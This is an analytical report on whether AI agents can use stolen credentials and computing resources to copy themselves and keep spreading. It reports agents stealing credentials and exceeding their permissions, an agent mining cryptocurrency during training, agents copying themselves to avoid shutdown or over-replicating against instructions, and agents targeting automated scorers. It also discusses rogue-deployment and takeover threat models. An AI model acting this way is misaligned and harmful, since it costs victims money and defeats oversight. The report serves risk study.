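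The attacker CrowdStrike described could not use the AI models at first because the stolen key did not permit it. The attacker obtained wider permissions and then completed the provider's requirements for model access. Google similarly found that several victims had never turned on the AI services that the thieves used. Sysdig, also a vendor, says attackers have generally shifted from abusing models that a victim already uses to enabling new ones. A company may therefore have to pay for stolen inference even if it doesn't use AI models itself.

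Some thieves use the access themselves, and others sell it. Google describes gateways, which it calls "LLM Mixers", that pool stolen keys and pass customers' requests on to the models. One such service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use and left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs. At that price, the service would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million. An agent that sold stolen inference would therefore earn much less than the inference cost the victim.

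Cohen and Fogel (2026), of the security company Pillar Security, documented another resale marketplace. Their decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days, from December 2025 to January 2026. This is vendor data too, and it mostly concerns AI servers their owners had left open, not stolen keys. The total also includes a campaign unrelated to the marketplace.

Many of the people who buy cheap model access probably don't plan to attack anyone. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an academic study of unofficial services that sell access to leading models, attributes the demand partly to regional restrictions and partly to prices that individual researchers and students can't afford.

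Other buyers do use stolen access for attacks. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports, based on data from the security vendor Bitsight, that stolen keys power an autonomous hacking tool that criminals sell on their forums. So agents already run on stolen inference, but people arranged this for them.

METR became a target again in May 2026, when attackers made heavy use of agents to look for weaknesses in its public systems. A tip-off suggested they may have wanted access to the most advanced models. METR found no evidence that they got any non-public data.

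People can also get inference without stealing a paid key. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, studied 513 open-source projects that turn the free access offered through a chat website or coding tool into a service that any program can use. Of these projects, 93% were created in 2026. About 19% of the 1,588 routes the researchers traced from the projects to AI models could choose or switch between accounts, which lets someone with several accounts combine the free allowances.

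These projects usually break the provider's rules. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could examine, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved. The study is independent of the security vendors, but it counted projects and did not measure how much inference people got through them. It still suggests that an agent that needs a little extra inference might not have to steal a credential.

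### ROME and the chips it already had

ROME, an agent developed by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, acquired computing power during training without using a stolen credential. Its developers describe the events in *Let It Flow* (2025).

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The violations included attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network, but the violations recurred at irregular times across different training runs. The developers compared the firewall's records with their own and found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They saw in the agent's logs that it had started the actions itself.

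ROME used some of the chips assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a connection from a cloud machine to an outside address. This type of connection can let someone outside get past a firewall that blocks incoming traffic. The task instructions did not ask for mining or the connection, and the developers say the tasks required neither.

This was resource acquisition, because ROME used the chips for something other than the work it was given them to do. But it already had access to those chips, so the case is no evidence that an agent will steal a key to get more.

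The July agents mostly sought access that they thought would help with their tests, whereas ROME took computing power that its task did not need. ROME is therefore better evidence for a drive that goes beyond the task, but only if the agent was pursuing the mining as a goal of its own, which the paper does not establish.

The developers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training an agent with reinforcement learning to use tools. This sounds like Bostrom's argument that resources help with almost any goal, but the developers do not explain how ROME could have used the money. Its programming tasks came with tests of whether the code worked, and cryptocurrency would not have helped ROME pass them.

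The developers' account includes none of ROME's written reasoning from these episodes. It also doesn't give the number of chips, how long the mining lasted, or whether the mining earned anything. The developers report no experiment that would separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other possible causes.

Knowing who stood to receive the money would be especially useful. If ROME had set up its own cryptocurrency account, that would suggest a plan. If the money was going to a stranger, ROME might have run or imitated malicious code it had come across. This is conceivable because the developers drew training tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories, but they screened their data and do not suggest this explanation. The violations recurred across several runs, which makes a one-off accident less likely but fits either explanation.

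### Inference, machines and clusters

METR's credits could only be used to run the provider's models. To rent machines, the thieves would have had to sell the access and spend the proceeds. For an agent trying to expand, the type of computing power can therefore matter as much as the amount.

With inference from a stolen API key, an agent could work on a problem for longer or set more agents to work on it at once. The extra agents' harnesses could run on an ordinary computer. The original agent still would not have the model's weights, and cancelling the key would stop all the extra agents.

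Agents have at least tried to get inference this way. In September 2026, Alex Forman and colleagues published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation that draws on material the July agents had left on a public link-shortening service. The investigators pieced together more than 80,000 scripts and other fragments and found that agents had tried to query outside language models through Hugging Face's inference services. The scripts are better evidence of what the agents tried than of what they received, so the agents may have obtained very little inference. There is no public record of an agent using a stolen key on anything like the scale of the METR theft.

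A cloud account would be more useful for growth, because an agent could use it to rent chips and run an open-weight model on them. But the cloud company usually limits how many chips an account can rent, suitable ones may be unavailable, and the owner may notice the bill. Human thieves already use stolen cloud credentials to rent such chips, and according to Muncaster, Google lists this among the ways they profit from LLMjacking.

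No agent in the public cases is reported to have done the same. The July agents took over a container that another company's customer was renting, and used it mainly as a relay and workspace. In May, OpenAI's agents had also run a very small application on Hugging Face's machines. Anthropic's internal research model came closer to having a credential that could rent chips when it got into other organisations' cloud accounts, but access to an account does not always include that permission.

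An agent with administrator access to a cluster could start its own programs and stop other people's. It wouldn't need to rent machines, because the cluster is already running and someone else is paying for it. But it could use only the chips the cluster has, and taking over busy ones would disrupt work that the owner is likely to care about.

Agents have obtained administrator access to clusters at both Hugging Face and OpenAI, but this may not have given them much computing power of the kind a large model needs. The Hugging Face workers that the agents took over processed datasets. The OpenAI cluster belonged to a system that, according to OpenAI, gives each agent an isolated computer to work on. The models directing those agents may well have been running on different machines.

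Agents inside an AI company might reach such machines without stealing anything. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes a study for which METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR considered it plausible that these companies' own agents had both the ability and a motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without people knowing. This judgement does not mean that any agent had done so. ROME remains the clearest public case of an agent diverting AI chips to a purpose nobody had assigned, and it used them for mining rather than to run a model.

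## Can an agent use stolen access to run copies of itself?

Agents have done this in experiments. In May 2026, researchers reported that agents running on freely available models had broken into machines, taken a login and used it to install working copies of themselves. The researchers had told the agents to do this and had made the machines easy to break into. Nobody has reported an agent copying itself this way in a real incident, although OpenAI's agents gained control of computing clusters at both Hugging Face and OpenAI in July.

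### What counts as a copy

An agent can copy its own files without producing anything that runs. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a stricter definition. An agent has replicated itself if, without human help, it has created a running copy that is separate from the original and can do everything the original can. The copy is separate if it keeps working when someone switches the original off.

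A second harness connected to the same closed model would not count as an independent copy, because both agents would stop if the developer shut down its servers. Pan and colleagues therefore tested open-weight models.

An agent without access to its weights might instead try to train a successor. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several ways for a language model to reproduce, including training a new model on text generated by its parent. Small models reproduced and even evolved, because Hintze's selection favoured the better offspring. Hintze considers this kind of training technically and economically infeasible for large models for now. An agent running on a large closed model would therefore have to obtain the actual weights.

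Researchers also use the word "self-replication" for much easier things, such as installing somebody else's model or starting another instance of a service on a cluster the agent already manages. Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab's *Science of Frontier AI Risk Evaluation and Discovery*, from the group behind Pan and colleagues' experiments, warns against saying only that a model can self-replicate. It recommends always reporting the model, harness, environment, task and budget, since changing any of these can change the result. For example, an agent that fails when given one attempt might succeed when given twenty.

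### From separate steps to a whole copy

The first systematic tests date from 2023, when Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at ARC Evals (now METR) published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They wanted to know how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that an agent could make money, use it to get computing power, install itself on new machines, and change its approach when something failed. They did not require the agent to steal its own weights, because someone else might already have leaked them.

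Researchers gave four agents the same 12 tasks, most of them much easier than replicating in the real world. Three of the agents ran on versions of GPT-4 and one on an early Claude model. The agents succeeded in nine of the 48 runs. All four found a password in a computer's files. Some also made a phone call through an online service, found an election result on Wikipedia or listed the BBC's most-read articles. None completed any of the other eight tasks.

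One of those eight tasks was to install GPT-J, an early open-weight model, on a rented machine. The researchers gave each agent a cloud account, so it did not have to steal anything. The most successful agent rented a large machine and downloaded some of the code, but got no further. Another failed to save the key it needed.

The agents often mishandled credentials they were allowed to use. One wrongly concluded that its login for the phone service was invalid, and another stopped looking for the login after a single guess. When agents gave part of a task to a helper, they often forgot to pass on the account details. The agents also understood their own set-up poorly. One agent that was supposed to make its harness restart automatically after a crash tried a command that would have shut the agent down if the real harness had been on that machine.

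Kinniment and colleagues were measuring ability, so they did not let refusals end a run. When a model declined to do something, a human replaced its answer with a statement that the model would go ahead. They concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, but that their tests could not rule out this ability in the next generation of models.

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a larger set of tests which they developed at the UK's AI Security Institute. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover four areas: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to those machines.

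According to a blog post about the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tests, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. When only the hardest version of each task was counted, this fell to nine families. A model can reach that threshold with a low success rate per attempt. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten.

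The models were good at renting suitable machines through a provider's website and at sending cryptocurrency. They struggled to take weights from realistically protected storage and to set up agents that would keep running. They failed completely at faking the photographs for the identity checks that banks and similar companies require from new customers. A stolen account could get an agent past an identity check, since the real owner has already passed any checks.

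The main limitation is that Black and colleagues tested the steps separately. A model that can't do a necessary step probably can't replicate, but one that can do every step may still fail to complete them in a row. For example, an agent with a 70% chance of success at each of four steps will complete all four only 24% of the time. Models may also have failed some steps because they were unwilling to do them. The institute saw models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, or skip parts that seemed unethical.

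Pan and colleagues tested the whole sequence, but gave the agent access to the second machine from the start. The agent had to log in, move its files across, install whatever was missing, and start the model and the harness. Of the 32 systems, 11 managed this at least once in ten trials. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% for a model of that size to 70% for one with 123 billion.

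The test shows that fairly ordinary models could carry out the installation by early 2025. But it was a laboratory exercise in which both "machines" were isolated environments on one physical server, and it did not show whether an agent could obtain the access for itself.

### Palisade's experiment

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) combined the break-in with the installation. They work at Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

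In the main experiment, the agent ran in one isolated environment, and another ran a web application in which the researchers had planted a single weakness. They gave the agent the target's address and told it to break in, obtain the machine's login username and password, and use them to install a working model with its harness. No human helped during a run. The researchers counted a run as successful if the installed model answered a request.

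When an agent ran on an open-weight model, it copied that model. After breaking in, it started a helper agent and gave it the stolen login, so that the helper could begin the installation without a long history of earlier work to track. Agents running on Claude and GPT models handled both the break-in and the installation without a helper. They had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the open-weight models in the test.

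Air and colleagues calculated their success rates after leaving out every run in which the model refused the task. The last column of the table counts those refusals as failures.

| Model running the agent | Model installed | Successes, refusals left out | Successes, refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
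| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0 of 26 (0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
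| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0 of 127 (0%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

The success rate that excludes refusals is the better measure of capability, because a run the model declines to start gives no evidence of its skill. The rate that includes them shows how often this instruction led to a working installation. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so its rate falls by more than half when refusals are included. Claude Opus 4 never refused, so its two rates are the same.

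Neither column measures how likely agents are to replicate without being told to, because the researchers told every agent to replicate. Refusals are also an unreliable safeguard. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time against the first target, never against the second, and 78% of the time against later ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it to refuse less often.

Air and colleagues conclude that Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one high-end chip, "already matches" GPT-5.4. The evidence is fairly weak. Both models succeeded in a third of the runs they did not refuse, but their tasks differed somewhat, because GPT-5.4 had to install a larger model and did so without a helper. The samples are also small. A model that succeeds in 12 of 36 runs could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

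### Breaking in and installing

The researchers recorded how far each run got, which shows what each model could do with a stolen login. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working installation in only two. Opus 4.5 took control in all 37 runs it did not refuse and produced a working installation in six. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs and produced a working installation in 29.

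Opus 4 already broke in every time, so the large improvement over the nine months between it and Opus 4.6 came from using the access much better afterwards. An agent that finds an exposed login doesn't have to break in, so the relevant figure for it is the installation rate, which was 6% for Opus 4 and 83% for Opus 4.6.

The open-weight models had trouble both breaking into the target and copying themselves onto it. Qwen3.6-27B took control of the target in 28 of 48 runs and installed a working copy in 16 of those 28. Air and colleagues say that failures after the break-in usually happened because the agent ran out of room for its working history or the transfer took too long.

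### A chain across four machines

To test whether a working copy could make another, the researchers saved the state of a machine on which an agent had installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and set the new copy to attack a second target. They then repeated the process for a third stage. Excluding refusals, the copies succeeded in 10 of 114 runs at the second stage and 6 of 94 at the third.

Each of these rates covers only one stage, because the researchers began every stage with a copy that already worked. Multiplying the three success rates suggests that an agent that never refused and had only one attempt at each stage would complete the whole chain about once in 930 tries. An agent that could retry would do better. In a version where the helper itself launched the next agent, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did so in 1 of 16.

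The researchers also ran a chain on ordinary rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the second machine, took its login, installed a copy of itself and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy on the third machine did the same to the fourth. Each target had a different weakness and its own login. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or a little under an hour for each new copy.

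The researchers stopped the experiment there, though the last copy could have continued. They describe one such run, which shows that a chain is possible but not how often it would succeed. They had also arranged in advance where each copy would find its next target.

### Easy targets and borrowed weights

The targets were much easier than most real systems. Each had one weakness that took little skill to exploit, and no one was defending the targets or watching for intruders. The application gave access to the machine's login, which real web applications rarely do. The agents did not have to search for a target, and every target had the chips and storage that the new model needed. Air and colleagues expect that the main obstacle in the real world would be finding a reachable, weakly protected machine with that hardware.

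The weak defences are a less reassuring limitation than they might seem, because in the July attack OpenAI's agents stole production credentials from Hugging Face's live systems, which had working defences. But the attack took hundreds of agents several days, and it doesn't show that one small open-weight model could do the same.

The closed models' results are limited in a different way because the agents did not copy themselves. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, it started a weaker agent running Qwen on the new machine, which could still be dangerous. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that self-replication by something as powerful as Claude Mythos was "not currently feasible" because it would take so many resources.

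Smaller models cost far less to run. Air and colleagues estimate that a machine able to run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or at most $48 a day. An agent could easily cover that with a stolen cloud account, if the account had permission to rent the right chip.

The experiment probably understates what the best current agents can do. The newest model tested, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026 and is older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack. The researchers also used general-purpose harnesses and did not train any model for the task.

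### A worm with its own model

Better software around a small model can make a large difference. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) showed this with an agent designed to spread as a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so defenders could stop them by fixing the weaknesses those attacks relied on. This worm used an open-weight model to work out a new attack for each machine.

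Earlier tests had suggested that models small enough to run on a single chip were too weak for this. They tended to repeat failed attacks and lost track of credentials they had found. Guan and colleagues built a harness that stored the model's discoveries and supplied technical information when the model needed it. The harness let the worm exploit three weaknesses made public after the model's training ended.

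The researchers released the worm 15 times in a closed network of 33 machines, each with a common weakness, and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and placed copies on 20.4 (62%). (The paper gives the first share as 73.8%, but that is the share of the weaknesses found by the worm that it also exploited.) The longest chain of copies in any run, each made by the one before it, was seven generations.

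The worm installed a full copy, including the model, only on machines with a suitable chip. On weaker machines it installed just the harness, which sent its requests to a model on another captured machine. The average of 20.4 includes both kinds, so presumably fewer copies could have survived alone. But the worm did not need an API key, so no AI provider could have cut it off.

The network was more varied than the targets in Palisade's experiment, and the agent had to find its way around it. But the researchers had also planted the weaknesses in this network, and they had built the worm to spread. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence about what an attacker could build with such a model, but it has little bearing on whether an agent with an ordinary task would start to spread.

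### Replication without an instruction

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied more directly whether models tend to replicate themselves. They put 21 models in charge of a service on a cluster without telling them to replicate. The agent was one of the running instances of the service and had permission to manage the cluster, so it did not need to steal a credential.

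In one task, the agent had to bring an overloaded service back to a healthy load. Starting more instances is a normal way for an engineer to do this, so Zhang and colleagues looked at whether the agent started more than the task needed. Over ten trials, Claude Sonnet 4 created 20 new instances and never exceeded the required number, while Qwen2.5-72B created 66 and exceeded it every time. Both models always succeeded in replicating, so the difference would not have shown up in success rates alone.

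In the other task, an automatic process kept shutting down instances to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. The models ranked differently than in the first task. Claude Sonnet 4 created too many instances in nine of ten trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in seven, up from none, and OpenAI's o4-mini in three, down from six. How often a model over-replicates seems to depend so much on the situation that a single figure would mean little.

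Zhang and colleagues report that more than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication, and attribute some of this to survival pressure. The second task can't establish that motive, because the agent's instructions were to keep the service running and more instances helped with that. The researchers defined full success as moving the service to a new deployment that the automatic process would not shut down, so an agent with no interest in its own survival would have had the same reason to create one.

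The researchers tried to isolate the effect of a threat by varying the first task. When they forbade o4-mini to use the cluster's resources, it replicated in two of ten trials instead of nine. When they added that it would be shut down if it failed, it replicated in three. They call this a "concerning tendency" to ignore restrictions for the sake of self-preservation, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance.

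They also write that the Claude models stopped replicating when forbidden to use resources, but their results show this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 still created instances in every trial, though never more than the task needed. This is arguably the more troubling result, because the agent did something its instructions had forbidden.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that letting a model reason before it acts makes replication less risky. In the overload task, Qwen3-32B exceeded the required number of instances in eight trials with reasoning and ten without. In the shutdown task, it did so in seven trials with reasoning and only four without, yet they report a lower risk score with reasoning (0.70) than without (0.85). They calculate the score by multiplying the replication rate by the average of two numbers between 0 and 1: the share of trials with too many instances, and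 a scaled count of all instances. Without reasoning, the first number was 0.4 and the second was at most 1, so the score could be at most 0.70. The reported 0.85 must be a mistake, and the conclusion does not hold for this task.

Few of these instances would meet Pan and colleagues' definition of a copy. Zhang and colleagues ran the closed models through their providers' servers, so a new "Claude" instance contained no weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a broader risk report, uses the same two scenarios, although its definition of self-replication requires copying the weights. For closed models, the experiments measured something closer to excessive use of resources that the agent already controlled.

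Pan and colleagues observed an agent copy itself completely without being explicitly told to. In one scenario, an agent working on an unrelated task learned that humans planned to shut it down, and copied itself to another machine so that it could continue. The agent already had access to that machine, and the researchers had built the scenario to test whether this could happen.

Air and colleagues describe a similarly artificial experiment. Researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would make it comply with harmful requests, and the model then took what appeared to be its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. Taking the weights is only one step towards running a copy.

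By contrast, the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests from 2023 to 2025, according to Air and colleagues, even though its measure of models' ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% over that period.

None of these experiments has shown an agent choosing both to steal access and to use it to copy itself. Palisade's agents stole a login because they had been told to, and the agents that replicated without being told already had the access they needed. OpenAI's agents in July came closest, since they stole credentials on their own initiative and gained administrator access to clusters. But more copies would have done little for them, because OpenAI was already running more than a thousand agents on the same tests, and an open-weight model on a stolen machine would probably have been less capable than the models they ran on. The fact that nobody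 saw them try to copy themselves is therefore weak evidence about what an agent would do if more copies would help with its task.

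## Could such copies keep spreading and stay running?

An agent needs more than one working copy to last. In Palisade's four-machine chain, the researchers rented the machines and nobody tried to remove the copies. Outside a laboratory, a copy would run on somebody else's hardware, usually at somebody else's expense. To spread, the copies would have to multiply faster than people removed them.

### What a copy needs to keep running

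A copy first needs the model's weights, which an agent built on an open-weight model can get easily. Air and colleagues report that most of the successful agents copied the weights from the machine they were already on. A few, mostly running on Claude Opus 4.6, worked out for themselves that they could download the weights from Hugging Face. In both cases, the finished copy no longer depended on any outside service.

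An agent built on a closed model would have to steal the model's weights or continue with a substitute, such as a smaller model trained to imitate the original. The substitute would probably be less capable.

The copy also needs suitable chips. The largest model that copied itself in Palisade's experiment takes up about 119 GB and ran on two high-end chips, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller models needed only one chip, and Air and colleagues note that they are small enough for a top consumer graphics card. Only a small fraction of internet servers have suitable chips today, but that fraction will grow if small models keep improving.

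Someone has to pay for the computing power a copy uses. If the agent has broken into a machine, the machine's owner pays. If it rents one, it needs an income or a stolen cloud account. However it got the machine, the copy has to keep running after the owner notices it, or have made other copies by then.

### Why stolen credentials are a fragile base

A stolen credential is more useful for getting into a system than for staying there. The owner can cancel it at any time, and its use leaves traces in bills and logs. The thieves who took METR's API key kept their access for three weeks largely because METR never saw a bill.

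Other stolen access in the public cases ended sooner. The July agents had administrator rights on OpenAI's package server for about nine days, use of the Modal container for about four days, and access to Hugging Face's production systems for roughly two and a half days. These figures leave out thefts that no one has noticed, so the true average may be longer.

The agents did not cope well with losing access. Wijk and colleagues describe one that took an error message to mean the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. Another considered making a new token to replace an expired one, found that it lacked the access to do so, and also decided to wait.

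An agent could collect spare credentials in case the ones it uses stop working, although each theft is another chance to get caught. A stolen signing key would help more, because the agent could use it to create new credentials until the owner replaced the key.

Cancelling a stolen API key stops a copy that relies on that key for its model. But if an agent used a stolen login to install a model on someone's machine, changing the password will not stop the model. The owner has to find the program and shut it down, or rebuild the machine.

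### When the number of copies grows

If each copy makes *b* new working copies a day on average and runs for *T* days before someone removes it, it makes *b* × *T* new copies in total. The population grows if *b* × *T* is above one and eventually dies out if it is below one. Epidemiologists use the same condition to judge whether an infection will spread.

In an example with invented numbers, each copy makes one new copy every two days on average. If the machine's owner removes each copy after one day, it leaves an average of 0.5 new copies, and a hundred copies shrink to about six after four generations. If removal takes three days, each copy leaves an average of 1.5, and the hundred grow to about 500.

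The agent is equally skilled in both cases, and only how quickly the owners detect it differs. An agent that copied itself three times as fast but lasted only one day would also leave 1.5 copies, so speed of detection matters as much as the agent's skill.

A small group of copies can die out even if each copy makes more than one other on average before it is removed. If copies make new ones at a steady random rate, and removal is equally likely at any moment, an average of 1.5 new copies each still leaves a two-in-three chance that a single copy and all its descendants will die out. If there are ten copies at the start, the chance is under 2%. So it is much easier to stop an outbreak while there are only a few copies.

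Growth also slows as targets run out. If copies choose targets at random and waste time on machines already taken or repaired, an average of 1.5 new copies per copy falls to one when a third of the targets are gone.

The formula also works badly for copies that depend on the same thing, such as one stolen API key, because they can all disappear at once. Guan and colleagues' worm had a milder version of this weakness, since some copies relied on a model on another machine.

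In Air and colleagues' experiment, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Organisations took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by Mandiant. Putting these numbers into the formula gives 240 to 480 new copies from each copy. This is far too high, because it assumes that every attempt succeeds and that the next target is always ready, as it was in the experiment.

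The figures show that the copying itself would take little of the available time. If removal really took ten days, a copy would need to find and take over only one suitable machine in that time to replace itself. But only a limited number of weakly protected machines have the right chips, and their owners might notice sooner than usual that something else was using expensive hardware.

Owners might not notice a copy, though. Air and colleagues point out that large file transfers and busy chips are normal on machines that run AI models. Their agents also moved the files in several ways and set up each copy differently, so an owner who found one copy would not know exactly what to look for on the next machine.

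### The rogue replication threat model

In 2024, METR published its "rogue replication" threat model, which, according to Air and colleagues, treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. In 2023, Hjalmar Wijk, later one of the outside investigators of the July attack, had tried to define how capable an agent would have to be to pose such a danger.

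Wijk imagined an agent in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, its own weights and harness, and a modest amount of money. The agent would cross the threshold if it could pay for and create copies of itself and had a plausible way to resist being shut down. Wijk deliberately made the test easy because nobody could safely let an agent try this in the real world.

The agent had to earn more than it spent on running itself, for example through freelance work or cybercrime. One of Wijk's sample tasks was to build a website for a client, a job worth about $2,000. Renting a machine that can run the best of Palisade's small models costs at most $48 a day, so one such job would cover about six weeks.

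Later evidence has weakened the assumption that an agent needs an income. Palisade's agents took over machines directly, and in the real world the machines' owners would pay the bill. Sceptics of the threat model have emphasised that cloud companies can refuse to rent chips to suspicious customers. Stolen credentials could get around this obstacle, because a thief using an existing customer's account looks much less suspicious.

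No agent in the public cases has supported itself financially. Claude Mythos 5 failed to get money for a phone number, but it needed money it could spend immediately, so this is weak evidence about whether it could support itself.

Wijk also assumed that an agent able to go from one copy to a few could then make many. Palisade's chain and Guan and colleagues' worm now support the step from one to a few. Nobody has tested the step from a few copies to thousands in the real world. The growth condition gives reason to doubt that it would follow automatically, because a larger population uses up its targets and attracts more attention.

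To resist shutdown, the agent had to be either good at hiding or able to get computing power from several kinds of source, such as cloud companies in different countries and hacked data centres. Wijk reasoned that copies might differ from one another and erase the links between them, so that catching one would not lead to the rest. Wijk was not confident that either ability would be enough. The threshold did not require the agent to survive a drastic response, such as banks everywhere requiring customers to appear in person.

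The July attack gives mixed evidence on this question. The agents used machines and accounts at several companies, and agents were back on OpenAI's rebuilt package server within two days, though only because OpenAI had started new runs. But they made little effort to hide from people. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw of agents reasoning about falsifying their records, the intended target was the automated scorer. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The attack therefore can't show how long an agent trying to stay hidden would last.

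The assumption that the agent has its own weights now holds for any agent built on an open-weight model, but obtaining the weights remains a serious obstacle for agents built on the strongest closed models.

A person could also release self-copying agents deliberately, which would make it easier for the copies to keep spreading. The operator could pay for the first machines, pick targets and release new copies after every clean-up, so the population would not have to sustain itself. OpenAI expects attackers to adopt large groups of agents like the ones in July and considers this "a credible near-term threat" to companies.

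### What July 2026 implies for loss of control

AI safety researchers disagree about how close the July attack came to loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system.

Ajeya Cotra, another of the outside investigators, regards the July events as a major warning and possibly the last clear one. Speaking personally and not for METR, Cotra compares them with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit the tests its work had to pass. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated on projects that outlasted many of the agents working on them. Cotra feels this is more than halfway from that cheating to an AI takeover.

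In the scenario that worries Cotra most, agents set up a hidden, lasting "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, without needing to escape, and interfere with the systems meant to detect it. The company keeps building more capable models, which the agents recruit, and hands over more and more of its work to them. Eventually the agents control the company and the development of its future models. In late August, Cotra expected that leading agents would probably be able to start such a deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027. That forecast is for the first step, not for a takeover by that date.

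A rogue deployment of this kind would avoid most of the difficulties described above, because the company already has the weights and chips and launches thousands of agents for its own purposes. The agents would mainly have to avoid being noticed. METR judged a small rogue deployment plausible even before the July attack. The podcaster Wiblin, discussing METR's findings, attributes the motive to training that rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem.

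Other accounts of the July incident are less alarming. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. The magazine suggests that the models may not have thought they were cheating.

The agents' written reasoning contradicted that suggestion. It showed that they often knew the attack was outside their task, but their doubts stopped few of them. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours quickly took part.

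Still, the agents were trying to pass a test, which counts against reading the attack as an attempt to gain lasting control. Once such an agent submits its answer, it has little use for a machine that keeps running. Longer tasks could change that. Air and colleagues note that developers are training models to pursue goals over long periods, which makes staying in operation more useful to the models.

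OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. The size of the attack may well have depended on that combination. The individual elements were less rare. In May, OpenAI's agents had already left one another notes and used exposed tokens while working on ordinary tasks unrelated to hacking.

The way the attack faded is the strongest evidence against a self-sustaining population. Activity dropped after a large share of the runs ended on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, activity also fell because the agents found nothing useful about the scorer. The agents still running couldn't start replacements for those that had ended. On the public record, the July agents made no working copies of themselves, so their growth number was zero.

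Agents left behind small programs, which the investigators call "trip-wires", to send information about the scorer back to the message board after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. These programs ran without a model, so they were not copies of the agents, but they show that agents planned for work to continue after their own runs had ended.

No published account describes the weights of OpenAI's closed models leaving the company. OpenAI could therefore end the activity by shutting the models down and moving their weights to restricted storage. It could not have done this with an open-weight model that had spread to other people's machines. This control is less reassuring in Cotra's scenario, in which the weights never leave but the company doesn't realise that it has anything to shut down.

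The events of July are therefore weak evidence that agents can already spread by themselves. They better support the claim that agents can cooperate and gain administrator rights inside the company that runs them. Cotra's "more than halfway" is hard to assess because nobody has a way to measure how close a takeover is. The six-month forecast is more specific, but even if it came true, outsiders might not learn of the hidden deployment.

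The present risk might be low and still rise quickly. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report and judged that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because their capabilities were limited. That reason will weaken as the models improve. Air and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, agents a year later could handle tasks eight times as long.

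## Which defences limit what a stolen credential can do?

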